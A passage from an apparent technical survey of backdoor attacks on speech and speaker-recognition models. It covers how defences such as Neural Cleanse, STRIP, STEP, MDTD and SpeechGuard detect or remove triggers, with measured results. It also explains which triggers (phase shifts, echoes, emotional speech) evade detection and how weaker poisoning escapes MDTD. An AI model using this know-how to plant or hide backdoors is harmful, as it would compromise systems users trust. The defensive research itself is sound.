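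Other backdoors work only under an extra condition. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes face recognisers built to respond to a trigger only when the person also has some harmless feature, such as a smile. Neural Cleanse missed these backdoors, even when the trigger was a small white square, because it looks for a change that works on nearly all inputs. An equivalent for voice would be a tone that works only on angry speech.

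### Choosing what to search for in a recording

An image classifier receives pixels, so a defender has little choice about where to search for the trigger. With a voice model, the defender can search the waveform, usually a spectrogram, and perhaps MFCCs, and the same trigger can be small in one and large in another. The table uses a one-second recording with 16,000 waveform samples, 98 frames and 40 frequency bands.

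| Trigger | Part of the waveform that changes | Part of the mel spectrogram | Part of the MFCC grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tone throughout | All of it | One or two bands, 2.5–5% | Nearly all of it |
| Click lasting 10 milliseconds | 1% | Three or four frames, 3–4% | 3–4% |
| Raised pitch | Nearly all of it | Nearly all the speech | Nearly all the speech |

A steady tone covers most of the MFCC grid because the cosine transform mixes all 40 bands into every coefficient, so a search for a small mask should find it most easily in the spectrogram. The Audio BadNets trigger that Zhou and colleagues used is a block in the MFCC grid, so that grid is the best place to look for it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could search all three representations, but this would take three times the computation and raise the chance of a false alarm.

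The defender also has to decide whether the search should replace parts of the recording or add to it. The Neural Cleanse formula replaces parts of the input, as a sticker covers part of an image, but most audio triggers are additive. An additive search would look for a sound δ such that *x* + δ triggers the backdoor, and would penalise the size of δ. How that size is measured can affect which class looks abnormal, because a quiet tone that lasts a second may have more total energy than a loud click but a much lower peak.

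Replacement can still imitate some additive triggers in a spectrogram, such as a loud tone. The tone drowns out the speech in its frequency band, so the energy there is about the same whatever the person says, and a fixed value can approximate it. With a faint tone, the energy still varies with the speech.

Some triggers are easier to express as a replacement for part of the recording than as an added sound. *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (2023) describes a backdoor triggered by a short stretch of padding at the end of the speech. If the padding is silence and replaces the last few milliseconds, a mask can reproduce it exactly by setting those values to zero. A fixed added sound cannot do this, because it would have to cancel different speech in every recording. A second version pads with a piece of the recording itself, which neither kind of search can express as one fixed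 pattern.

If a trigger works anywhere in a recording, a search that fixes it at one position can still find it. Repair is harder, because training the model to ignore a sound at the start may leave it responsive to the same sound at the end. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the road-sign model nine triggers, identical white squares in different places. One round of detection and unlearning dealt with only one of them, but three rounds reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. With sound, the defender could also shift the recovered trigger to random positions during unlearning.

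### Turning a recovered pattern back into sound

A defender who searches the waveform gets a trigger they can play. They can only approximately convert a spectrogram pattern to audio, because they have to estimate the missing phases and the detail within each mel band. MFCCs lose more detail if the recogniser keeps only some of the coefficients, as many do.

The frames also overlap, so any real sound affects two or three neighbouring frames at once. A search that can change each frame independently may therefore find a pattern that no sound could produce. The model might respond strongly to that pattern, and the class would get a small mask even though nobody could activate the weakness through a microphone.

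To find a playable trigger, the defender can search the waveform while still measuring the trigger's size in the spectrogram. Almost all the steps from waveform to features are smooth calculations, so the program can trace the gradient back through them to the waveform. Unlearning doesn't require a playable trigger, because the defender can insert the pattern into the spectrograms of clean recordings and train on those.

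### Hundreds of speakers, and outputs without classes

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class. In the face model with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, or 5.2 hours in total. At that speed, 251 speakers would take about an hour, though a large speaker network could be much slower. Wang and colleagues found that the target's mask usually ranked among the smallest after about ten steps. They therefore stopped most searches early and completed only those for the 100 best candidates and another 100 random classes, which cut the time to 1.3 hours. The target's anomaly index barely changed, from 3.91 to 3.92.

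False alarms are a greater concern than time. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes without a backdoor, or about six speakers out of 250, would fall far enough below the median to have an index above 2. The full search on the 1,283-person model wrongly flagged 23 people, or 1.8%. Unlearning the triggers for these people as well reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%, so false alarms need not prevent a repair. However, they make it hard to tell whether the model has a backdoor at all.

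The index is useless when there are only two classes. Qiu and colleagues proved that it then always equals 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67, because the median of two sizes lies halfway between them. Both sizes are equally far from the median, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation. A speaker verification system that outputs only "accept" or "reject" would therefore pass the test whether or not it had a backdoor.

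For verification, the defender could instead treat each enrolled person as a class and search for a sound that brings everyone's embedding close to that person's. Each person who enrols later would need a new search. If the network still has the layer that classified its training speakers, the defender could also run the ordinary method on those speakers. This might catch the verification version of the multi-target attack, in which the attacker chooses training speakers whose embeddings resemble those of the enrolled victims.

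Trigger inversion is harder for transcription because the possible outputs are unlimited. A defender could choose some dangerous phrases and search for a sound that produces each one, but would miss every phrase not on the list. The defender would also have no natural set of innocent outputs for comparison, since a long sentence probably takes a larger change to the audio than a short one.

### A favourable test on spoken commands

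*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) includes a large test of Neural Cleanse on Speech Commands. The researchers trained 256 clean recognisers and 512 with backdoors, all LSTM networks for ten commands. Half of the backdoored models had a trigger that overwrote 0.05 to 0.2 seconds of the recording. The other half had a faint pattern blended into the whole recording, making up 5% to 20% of the mixture. Both attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time.

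The paper reports the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Overwritten patch or segment | Faint pattern over the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 91.21% | 96.68% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.43% | 89.94% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 53.71% | 57.23% |

Neural Cleanse did about as well on speech as on handwritten digits, and far better than on photographs, so nothing inherent in sound prevents trigger inversion from working.

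Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by summing the mask's values, so a long trigger can count as small if it is faint enough. A mask of 0.1 across all 16,000 measurements adds up to 1,600, the same as completely overwriting a tenth of a second. By this measure, both kinds of trigger ranged from 800 to 3,200. This may explain why the faint pattern did not escape detection, even though large triggers are supposed to.

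These conditions were favourable because every trigger was a fixed pattern, which the Neural Cleanse formula can express exactly, and the networks were fairly small. The area under the curve measures only how well the scores separate the two groups, but a defender with a single model needs a threshold. The paper does not report how many backdoored recognisers had an index above 2.

None of the speech models had a backdoor like the one in the 2018 digit recogniser, which sends each class to a different one. Such a backdoor has no single target for Neural Cleanse to find. On the two image tasks, Neural Cleanse scored 51.46% and 52.34% against these backdoors, barely better than guessing. A defender could instead search every pair of source and target classes, but that would take 90 searches for ten commands and 62,750 for 251 speakers.

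The paper's own detector scored above 99.8% on both kinds of speech trigger without reconstructing them. The method trains 4,096 small recognisers, half of them with backdoors, and the detector learns to distinguish the two groups by their outputs. Training on triggers of the same general types as those in the test gave it an advantage. It also doesn't give the defender a reconstructed trigger that the model could be trained to unlearn.

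### Why one added sound cannot reproduce a phase shift

A pure tone shows why no fixed added sound can reproduce the phase shift in GDBACK, the attack by Xiong and colleagues. Let the tone have amplitude *A*, frequency ω and starting phase θ. To shift its phase by φ, a defender would have to add the difference between the shifted tone and the original:

*A* sin(ω*t* + θ + φ) − *A* sin(ω*t* + θ) = 2*A* sin(φ/2) cos(ω*t* + θ + φ/2)

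The added wave has 2 sin(φ/2) times the amplitude of the tone. For a shift of 60 degrees this factor is 1, so the added wave is as strong as the tone, even though the result may sound the same. The added wave also depends on *A* and θ, which differ between recordings.

If a second recording contains the same tone half a cycle later, it needs the same added wave turned upside down. If the defender adds the first recording's wave instead, the second tone becomes 1.73 times as strong and its phase moves 30 degrees in the wrong direction. When starting phases are spread evenly over the cycle, the required changes average to zero, so silence is the fixed sound with the smallest average squared error.

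Replacement doesn't solve the problem, because it would overwrite the speech with one fixed phase pattern. Searching the spectrogram doesn't help either, because the slight traces the trigger leaves there also depend on the speech.

Neural Cleanse might still detect a phase trigger, because it only needs to find some small pattern that leads to the target. In the face model with the tiny recovered trigger, the pattern it found looked quite different from the attacker's. A speaker network might likewise respond to a fixed sound that activates the same internal features as the phase trigger.

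### Neural Cleanse on GDBACK

Xiong and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to a speaker identification model with a GDBACK backdoor, and no reconstructed trigger stood out. The true target had an anomaly index of 1.71. Several other speakers had a similar or higher index, so a threshold low enough to flag the target would have flagged them too.

If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 11 of 250 non-target speakers would have masks at least as small as the target's by chance. A speaker in a model without a backdoor could therefore easily have the same index as the target.

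The phase calculation is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because Xiong and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on the same network with a simple tone as the trigger. If Neural Cleanse had missed the tone too, the depth of the network or the number of speakers would be a better explanation. They also don't specify whether the search changed the waveform or the spectral features, although this choice could decide the outcome.

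The two audio tests of Neural Cleanse differ in task, network, number of classes, trigger and measure of success, so they do not show that inversion works for command recognition but not for speaker recognition, or that it fails against all transformations. There is little other evidence. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues described fine-pruning as the only known defence of its kind adapted to audio, and BackdoorMBTI's *Defenses*, the documentation for a toolkit that covers sound, lists Neural Cleanse for images only.

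### Searching inside the network or over transformations

Later methods drop the assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern in the input. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang and colleagues look for the trigger in the network's internal features, where triggered and clean inputs are separable even if the trigger is a change of style. Their method identified backdoored image models with an average accuracy of 93%. *UNICORN* (2023) proposes a single framework for inverting different kinds of trigger.

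The same approach makes sense for GDBACK. The network has to classify every triggered recording the same way, so their internal features must become more alike at some point before the output. A search for the trigger at that point wouldn't need to express the phase shift as a sound.

*FreeEagle* (2023) searches inside the network without using any clean data:

1. Cut the network at a middle layer and keep the later part.
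2. For each class, search for a set of internal features that makes the later part choose that class.
3. Feed in those features and record the probabilities of all the other classes.
4. Check whether one class gets unusually high probabilities from the features of the others.

The fourth step relies on the idea that a backdoored model gives the trigger's features priority over ordinary ones, which leaves a slight bias towards the target even when the trigger is absent. To measure it, FreeEagle averages the probabilities that each class receives from the others and calculates

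score = (highest average − third quartile) ÷ (third quartile − first quartile)

On road signs, the method identified 99% of the models with a patch trigger and all of those whose trigger was a photographic filter over the whole picture. It wrongly flagged 3% of clean models in both tests. On CIFAR-10, it found 98% of the patch backdoors and 85% of the filter backdoors. The filter is a transformation trigger, as a change in pitch or phase would be, so these results are encouraging for detecting such backdoors in voice recognition.

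FreeEagle's main tests used four image collections, and a defender would have to adapt the method before using it on speech. Similar classes also give each other high probabilities, as cats and dogs do in CIFAR-10 and as "go" and "no" might in a command recogniser. FreeEagle allows for this by comparing the score with a typical value for clean models, set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones. A defender would need to find the right value for voice models. The method also doesn't produce a trigger that the defender could make the model unlearn.

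A defender could also search over transformations of the recording. For GDBACK, the defender could look for one phase shift per frequency, apply the same shifts to every recording, and penalise large ones. Such shifts could represent the trigger exactly. Xiong and colleagues suggest a related test of how controlled phase changes affect a model.

Their own measurements of the GDBACK filter, which has ten identical stages, indicate how difficult the search might be. Attack success was 0.60% with two stages, 16.60% with four, 67.90% with six and 94.40% with eight. Success therefore rises gradually once the shift is strong enough, which should help a gradient-based search. But a search that starts from unaltered speech would produce almost no effect at first, and the filter also has to be close to the right frequency.

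The defender would still have to guess the type of transformation. A search over phase shifts would not find a change of speed, and neither a search over phase shifts nor one over speeds would find the trigger that Krčo and colleagues used, which was a particular person's natural voice. To reconstruct it, a defender would have to search over possible voices.

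## Checking or cleaning each recording at run time

Reconstructing a trigger requires access to the model's weights and a good guess about the trigger's form. Defenders can instead check or clean each incoming recording without changing the model, and some methods for doing this need only the model's outputs. Because none of these methods remove the backdoor, defenders have to apply them to every recording the model receives.

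### How STRIP works

STRIP detects inputs whose predicted label stays the same when blending them with other inputs should change it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it in *STRIP* on a handwritten-digit classifier, with a small square as the trigger and 7 as the target label. When they blended a clean picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits, the classifier's answers varied. When the 8 carried the square, the classifier labelled every blend as 7. A trigger that works on any input is useful to an attacker, but it usually works on blends too, which makes it detectable.

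For a command recogniser, the defender overlays other recordings on the suspect one and reads the probabilities that the model gives to each word. The uncertainty of a single prediction is its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of word *i*. The entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one word, and log₂ 10, or about 3.32, if it assigns the same probability to all ten. STRIP averages the entropy over all the overlays and flags the recording if the average is too low. The invented figures below are for someone saying "stop", with and without the faint tone that triggers "up".

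| Overlaid word | Probabilities without the tone | Entropy | Probabilities with the tone | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | "stop" 0.50, "left" 0.50 | 1.00 | "up" 0.98, "stop" 0.02 | 0.14 |
| "go" | "go" 0.75, "stop" 0.25 | 0.81 | "up" 0.99, "go" 0.01 | 0.08 |
| "no" | "no" 0.50, "stop" 0.25, "go" 0.25 | 1.50 | "up" 0.95, "no" 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 1.10 | | 0.17 |

The defender can set the threshold using only clean recordings. To accept false alarms on 1% of clean speech, they calculate the average entropy for each of 2,000 clean recordings and use the 20th lowest value as the threshold.

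The entropy formula measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for each blend, not whether the predicted word changes between blends. If the overlaid recordings are much louder than the suspect one, the model may classify the blends as "left", "go" and "no", each with near certainty. The predictions vary, as they should for a clean recording, but every entropy is low, so STRIP raises a false alarm.

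### STRIP on spoken commands

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended STRIP to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA. For audio, they trained two convolutional networks to recognise the spoken digits "zero" to "nine". One processed the sound as a one-dimensional signal and the other as a spectrogram. The trigger, a random noise, worked 98.36% of the time on the first network and 99.43% on the second. They overlaid 100 recordings on each input.

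| Clean recordings wrongly flagged | Triggered recordings missed, one-dimensional network | Triggered recordings missed, spectrogram network |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.05% | 4.65% |
| 3% | 5.30% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 7.10% | 7.80% |
| 0.5% | 9.85% | 9.35% |

The abstract gives a lower average miss rate for audio, 3.55% with 3% false alarms. This figure is for the one-dimensional network and excludes triggered recordings on which the attack failed. Excluding them is reasonable, since a failed attack does no harm, but the miss rate for the spectrogram network stays at 5.45%.

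STRIP-ViTA did somewhat worse on sound than on images, where it missed nothing in tests with the researchers' own backdoors. It still worked against noise triggers of different lengths, and on a recogniser with two triggers for two different targets. Gao and colleagues also found that ten overlays were enough for the one-dimensional network. Using them raised the processing time per recording from 1.58 to 2.56 milliseconds.

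False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. If one recording in 10,000 contains a trigger, a defence with a 3% false alarm rate will wrongly flag about 300 clean recordings for each one with a trigger. Rejecting them all would annoy users, so the defender needs a better way to handle flagged recordings.

*SpeechGuard* offers a detector called S-STRIP and a way to clean the recordings it flags. It is a conference paper from 2024, although the manuscript appeared online only in July 2026, so its remark about a gap in speech defences describes the earlier date. S-STRIP controls the volume of the overlay. If *x* is the suspect recording and *p* the overlay, the model receives *x* + α*p*, where

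α = √(energy of *x* ÷ (10^(*q*/10) × energy of *p*))

The energy is the sum of the squared waveform measurements, and *q* is the chosen difference in decibels. The researchers set *q* to 10, so the overlay always has a tenth of the recording's energy.

The tests of S-STRIP used ten spoken commands and three triggers: random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, and a pulse at 6,000 hertz. The pulse is described as ultrasonic, but people can hear that frequency. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, S-STRIP missed at most 0.75% of triggered recordings on a convolutional network. On an LSTM with an attention mechanism, it missed 2.55% with the noise, 5.20% with the pulse and 6.50% with the environmental sound. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate for the environmental sound rose to 16.10%.

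Detection was also harder with the LSTM on a second dataset, which contained spoken digits, so both the network and the trigger affect detection. The paper has no comparison with ordinary STRIP, so it is unclear how much the volume control helped.

### Triggers that an overlay weakens

These experiments all used additive triggers, which survive mixing. If *x* is the recording, *t* the trigger and *r* the overlay, the model receives *x* + *t* + *r*, which still contains all of *t*. With a transformation trigger *S*, the model receives *S*(*x*) + *r*, and only the *S*(*x*) part carries the trigger.

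An echo is a simple example. Belluomini (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Neural Networks*, used echoes of less than a millisecond, which listeners can't hear, as triggers for a small command recogniser, and found that they bypassed STRIP-ViTA. An echo adds a delayed and weaker copy of the recording to itself. If the delay is *d* and the copy has *a* times the original amplitude, the echo multiplies the strength of each frequency *f* by

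√(1 + *a*² + 2*a* cos(2π*fd*))

With a delay of half a millisecond and *a* = 0.5, the echo raises the amplitude of frequencies around 2,000 and 4,000 hertz by 50% and halves it around 1,000 and 3,000 hertz. The model can learn this pattern of peaks and dips. An ordinary recording superimposed on the audio lacks this pattern and partly fills the dips, which is probably why the trigger no longer controls the output.

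Overlays can disrupt an emotional voice in a similar way. Anger affects pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, and a second voice fills the pauses and masks changes in loudness. *EmoBack* tested STRIP-ViTA against emotional triggers and concluded that pruning was the only promising defence it tried.

Some attacks instead fit a different trigger to each recording, as DRL-CLBA does with its hidden sounds. An overlay changes the recording, so the hidden sound may no longer match it and the attack may escape detection. A backdoor that works only on certain words could also escape. If a trigger tone changes the model's output from "stop" to "up" but does not affect "left", mixing in "left" may break the attack. Gao and colleagues limit their method to triggers that work on any input and describe triggers tied to a class as an open problem.

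However, overlaying other audio doesn't always disable a transformation trigger. Xiong and colleagues mixed background speech into recordings for their speaker identification model, at 5 decibels below the main voice. Clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 49.2%, but GDBACK, their phase trigger, still worked 88.2% of the time. The trigger may survive because its phase shift is strongest around 4,000 hertz, where an overlaid voice often has little energy. STRIP relies on this kind of contrast between clean and triggered recordings, so it might catch GDBACK, but Xiong and colleagues did not test STRIP-ViTA.

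### STEP and its second test

If an overlay easily destroys a trigger, other disturbances may destroy it too. STEP, which Wang and colleagues released in March 2026, therefore combines overlays with a second test, in which the defender makes changes that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the label flips. For example, a room-echo trigger may stop working when the defender adds another room's echo, and the model then names the real speaker again.

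STEP needs only the final label, and it works as follows:

1. Submit the recording and note the label.
2. Overlay other speech at three volumes, with five different recordings at each, and calculate how often the label changes at each volume.
3. Make 11 supposedly harmless changes, including added noise, room echoes, low-pass filtering, resampling and changes of speed, and note which of them change the label.
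4. Score how unusual each set of results is compared with clean recordings.
5. Combine the two scores and flag the recording if the result exceeds a threshold.

The invented results below show why the two tests complement each other.

| Recording | Share of labels changed by quiet, medium and loud overlays | Labels changed by the 11 harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 1 |
| With a tone | 0, 0, 0.2 | 2 |
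| With a room echo | 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 8 |

The tone stands out in the overlay test because its label is too stable, and the room echo stands out in the second test because its label is too fragile. To score the results, Wang and colleagues use a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns the normal range from clean examples only. They then give more weight to the test with the steadier scores on clean speech. If σ₁² is the variance of the clean scores in the overlay test and σ₂² the variance in the second test, the overlay test's weight is

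β = (1/σ₁²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the variances are 0.04 and 0.01, the overlay test gets a weight of 25 ÷ 125 = 0.2 and the second test gets 0.8.

Wang and colleagues compared STEP with four detectors developed for images. The main test used an x-vector model that identifies 251 LibriSpeech speakers, with seven different triggers. They measured two things:

- **AUROC** is the area under the curve, calculated here for recordings instead of whole models. It is the chance that a triggered recording gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one.
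- **Equal error rate** is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of triggered recordings as it wrongly flags among clean ones. Lower is better.

The first five columns of figures give the AUROC.

| Trigger | STRIP | NEO | SCALE-UP | TeCo | STEP | STEP's equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 99.97% | 48.91% | 50.05% | 8.82% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
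| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97% | 47.27% | 49.99% | 85.36% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Natural sound | 100.00% | 50.14% | 50.00% | 10.34% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| PBSM | 91.61% | 49.82% | 50.00% | 16.40% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| JingleBack | 88.42% | 50.17% | 50.00% | 21.04% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Room echo (TrojanRoom) | 76.23% | 50.44% | 50.01% | 4.77% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| Emotion (EmoBack) | 76.56% | 50.16% | 50.01% | 13.02% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
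| Average | 90.39% | 49.56% | 50.01% | 22.82% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

STRIP was as good as STEP on the three additive triggers and clearly worse on the other four. Its average equal error rate was 13.54%. STRIP still detected the emotion and room-echo triggers well above chance, so an overlay weakens these triggers without fully disabling them. NEO and SCALE-UP did no better than chance.

TeCo corrupts the input in several ways and looks for unusual patterns in how easily the label changes. On six of the seven triggers, it usually ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the score and get 95.23% for the room echo, but the ultrasonic tone would then drop to 14.64%. Wang and colleagues explain that TeCo's corruptions damaged ordinary speech more than they damaged the triggers. STEP's second test relies on the opposite, so the choice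 and strength of the disturbances must matter a great deal.

Wang and colleagues also discuss Beatrix, an image detector that checks for unusual correlations in the network's internal activity and is especially effective against triggers that vary between inputs. It might suit voice triggers that vary in the same way, but it needs access to the model's internals, and they did not include it in the comparison.

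Each of STEP's two tests is weaker on some triggers than others. With overlays alone, the AUROC was 99.84% for the sine tone but only 56.61% for emotion and 58.13% for the room echo. With the harmless changes alone, it was 89.52% for the tone and about 94% for the other two. The overlay test uses the same idea as STRIP but did much worse on emotion, probably because STRIP can also use the probabilities, which may shift noticeably before the label changes.

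STEP also worked on other models with the same settings, though the defender has to collect new clean results for each one. The AUROC was 98.32% for speaker identification with ECAPA-TDNN and 97.5% for command recognition with an x-vector model. It fell to 92.6% and 91.5% on two other command recognisers, with equal error rates of 10.6% and 11.7%. On a speaker verification system with a fixed tone as the trigger, the AUROC was 99.8%.

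STEP also caught every successful attack in a test with triggers played through a loudspeaker, but that test used only ten recordings for each combination of trigger, task and phone. STEP's average equal error rate of 4.54% is too high for rejecting recordings outright, because at that rate the defence wrongly flags about one clean recording in 22.

The main experiments may have made detection easier, because Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, compared with 5% in the GDBACK study. Heavier poisoning should make a trigger more dominant and so easier to find with overlays. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to evade both of STEP's tests, since a trigger that survives every distortion will tend to dominate an overlay. They leave testing this against an attacker who knows how STEP works for future work.

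GDBACK would be a good test of the second part of STEP. Low-pass filtering, resampling and background noise barely weaken it on ECAPA-TDNN, so these changes would rarely flip the label. A change of speed might flip it, because playing a recording an eighth faster raises its frequencies by an eighth, and the backdoor almost stopped working when Xiong and colleagues moved the filter's frequency that far. But speeding up a recording also raises the speaker's pitch, and could flip the labels of clean recordings.

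### Measuring how far a recording is from another label

A defender can also ask how large a disturbance it takes to change the label. Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *MDTD*, found that image models usually classify triggered inputs more firmly than clean ones, so it takes more noise to push them over the boundary to another class. For each input, MDTD searches for the smallest change δ that alters the label. It compares the size of δ with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for a set of clean inputs, and flags the input if

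|δ − μ| > ασ

The defender chooses α according to the acceptable rate of false alarms. If the clean distances follow a normal distribution, a rate of 15% corresponds to α = 1.44. A defender with access to the weights can use the model's gradients to search for the boundary, but otherwise has to find it by submitting many slightly different inputs.

Rajabi and colleagues tested MDTD on an LSTM that recognises ten spoken commands. One trigger overwrote a short part of the recording with noise and the other blended faint noise into it. They set the threshold for 15% false alarms, but on new clean recordings the rate was 20.4% with the simpler of two search methods. The paper summarises the results with a score that it calls F₁:

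F₁ = 2 × (share of triggered caught) × (share of clean passed) ÷ (sum of the two shares)

This differs from the usual F₁ score, which combines precision and recall. MDTD scored 0.81 for both triggers, and solving the equation gives a detection rate of about 82%. It therefore missed nearly a fifth of the triggered recordings and wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean ones. STRIP-ViTA did much better with a similar noise trigger, though on different networks. The audio test covered only the version of MDTD that needs the model's weights.

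Rajabi and colleagues studied how an attacker might evade MDTD on images by making the backdoor less reliable. When half of the poisoned training images kept their correct label, the attack success rate of a white-square trigger fell from 97.4% to 71.03%, and the detection score fell from 0.77 to 0.16. The score fell much less for the other five triggers. The researchers consider such attacks impractical because the backdoor fails more often, but that depends on the use. A backdoor that unlocks a phone seven times in ten may be enough for an attacker. The same tactic might work against STRIP, which also relies on the trigger being dominant.

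### Filtering, resampling and compression

A defender can skip detection and process every recording in the hope of damaging any trigger it contains. This takes little computation and needs no access to the model, but it succeeds only if the processing harms the trigger more than the speech. For example, Wang and colleagues cite TrojanModel, an attack on transcription whose trigger stopped working after ordinary low-pass filtering and resampling.

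Xiong and colleagues tried four kinds of processing on GDBACK. Resampling to 8,000 measurements a second removes everything above 4,000 hertz, and their low-pass filter removes everything above 3,400 hertz. Phase jitter makes small random changes to the phase, and random all-pass filtering also shifts the phase. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success for speaker identification on LibriSpeech.

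| Network | No processing | Resampling | Low-pass filter | Phase jitter | Random all-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 98.89% / 99.70% | 10.32% / 91.81% | 13.59% / 98.92% | 98.85% / 99.66% | 98.92% / 99.66% |
| x-vector | 99.56% / 98.71% | 9.98% / 78.40% | 13.39% / 96.82% | 99.56% / 98.65% | 99.56% / 98.75% |
| RawNet3 | 99.33% / 94.89% | 55.60% / 96.72% | 94.13% / 98.21% | 99.22% / 94.85% | 98.31% / 93.40% |

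Filtering and resampling made ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector almost useless without stopping the attack. The trigger is centred on 4,000 hertz, but its phase shift extends to lower frequencies, so the low-pass filter leaves some of it in place. Attack success may also have stayed high partly because the damaged models name the target speaker for many recordings, with or without a working trigger. That can't explain the low-pass filtering result on RawNet3, which still identified 94.13% of clean recordings correctly while the attack succeeded 98.21% of the time.

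The phase-based methods, by contrast, preserved both the speech and the trigger. A second all-pass filter adds its own phase shift to the trigger's but doesn't cancel it.

Compressing each recording could remove a faint trigger, because compression discards details that listeners are unlikely to notice. But Xiong and colleagues cite an attack called CBA that uses audio compression as the trigger. A defender who compressed every recording in a similar way could activate that backdoor for ordinary users.

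Emotional triggers also withstand simple processing. *EmoBack* tested three methods, and none showed promise. They included quantization, which rounds each waveform measurement to a coarser scale, and median filtering, which replaces each measurement with the median of its neighbours. This makes sense, because a listener can still hear that someone is angry after such processing.

Voice activity detection can cut out a click or birdsong that falls in a pause in speech. It could also trim silent padding from the end of a recording, which would remove the simpler PaddingBack trigger. It is unlikely to remove PBSM's short sound, which plays at the loudest point.

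### Removing the trigger and keeping the speech

A more targeted approach is to find the trigger in the recording and remove only that. Februus does this for images. According to Gao and colleagues, it uses a visual explanation tool to find the region that most influences the model's decision, cuts it out and fills the gap with a generated image. A defender may not need to fill anything in after removing an additive audio trigger, because the speech is still there.

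*SpeechGuard* cleans each recording with a mask over its spectrogram. At each point in time and frequency, the mask is 1 if the speech has more energy than the trigger and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the spectrogram by the mask silences the points where the trigger dominates. Suppose the speech has an energy of 9 at one point and 1 at another, and the trigger has an energy of 4 at both. The mask keeps the first point, with some of the trigger still in it, and silences the second, including the speech there.

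The defender can't calculate this mask for a new recording because they don't know the trigger. *SpeechGuard* therefore trains an autoencoder, a small neural network, to predict the mask. The network learns from 100 recordings that S-STRIP has flagged, each paired with a clean recording, usually of the same word. The table gives the results for ten spoken commands.

| Network | Trigger | Attack success before and after | Triggered words recognised after cleaning | Clean words recognised before and after cleaning |
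|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Random noise | 99.34% → 2.27% | 61.09% | 96.90% → 60.44% |
| Convolutional | Environmental sound | 98.76% → 4.11% | 86.98% | 96.98% → 86.39% |
| Convolutional | 6,000-hertz pulse | 99.10% → 2.66% | 94.07% | 97.15% → 93.90% |
| LSTM | Random noise | 97.95% → 1.15% | 61.21% | 92.17% → 60.42% |
| LSTM | Environmental sound | 99.68% → 1.49% | 86.37% | 93.40% → 85.64% |
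| LSTM | 6,000-hertz pulse | 99.28% → 1.08% | 95.18% | 95.68% → 95.05% |

The cleaning stopped nearly all the attacks, and the model usually recognised the real word afterwards. The amount of speech lost depends on how much of the spectrogram the trigger covers. Removing the pulse leaves most of the speech intact because the pulse occupies a narrow band, while the mask for random noise silences much of the speech because the noise covers many frequencies.

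Cleaning only the flagged recordings limits the extra errors. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the defender would clean about 50 of every 1,000 clean recordings. Even in the worst case in the table, the convolutional network with random noise, this would cause about 18 extra errors, compared with about 365 if the defender cleaned all 1,000.

The researchers also tried a mask with values between 0 and 1, which reduces the trigger gradually and keeps more of the speech. But it left enough of the trigger to make the attack more successful, and the model recognised fewer words correctly.

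The training step may be hard to reproduce in practice. To pair a flagged recording with a clean one of the same word, the defender has to know which word was spoken, and the backdoored model gets it wrong. Someone could label the 100 recordings by hand, but the system would also have to flag 100 real attacks before it could clean any. False alarms among those recordings would teach the network little about the trigger.

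This kind of mask is also unlikely to work on transformation triggers. It changes only the magnitudes, which *SpeechGuard* then combines with the recording's phase to rebuild the sound, so GDBACK's phase shift would largely remain. The mask also could not reverse PBSM's raised pitch or VSVC's voice conversion. However, Sun and colleagues combined speech enhancement with pruning, and the enhancement alone cut attack success to about a quarter for PBSM and a third for VSVC.

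## Large pre-trained speech models

Researchers mostly tested the defences described so far on small networks trained from scratch for one task. Developers now often adapt a large model that someone else has trained on speech. On these models, fine-tuning has removed backdoors that pruning could not, but it has sometimes undermined the reason for using a pre-trained model.

### One model, many tasks

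HuBERT, from Meta, and WavLM, from Microsoft, are foundation models for speech. They are pre-trained on unlabelled recordings with some stretches hidden, and learn to predict what kind of sound each hidden frame contained. The trained model turns a recording into representations, lists of numbers that describe the sound at each moment. A developer can download the model, add a small network on top and train it for transcription, speaker verification or another task with little labelled data.

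An attacker who publishes a tampered copy of a pre-trained speech model doesn't know how people will use it, so there may be no label, such as "up", to target. The attacker can instead make the model's representations useless whenever the trigger is present. Because this kind of backdoor has no target class, it has no attack success rate in the usual sense, so researchers compare the model's errors with and without the trigger.

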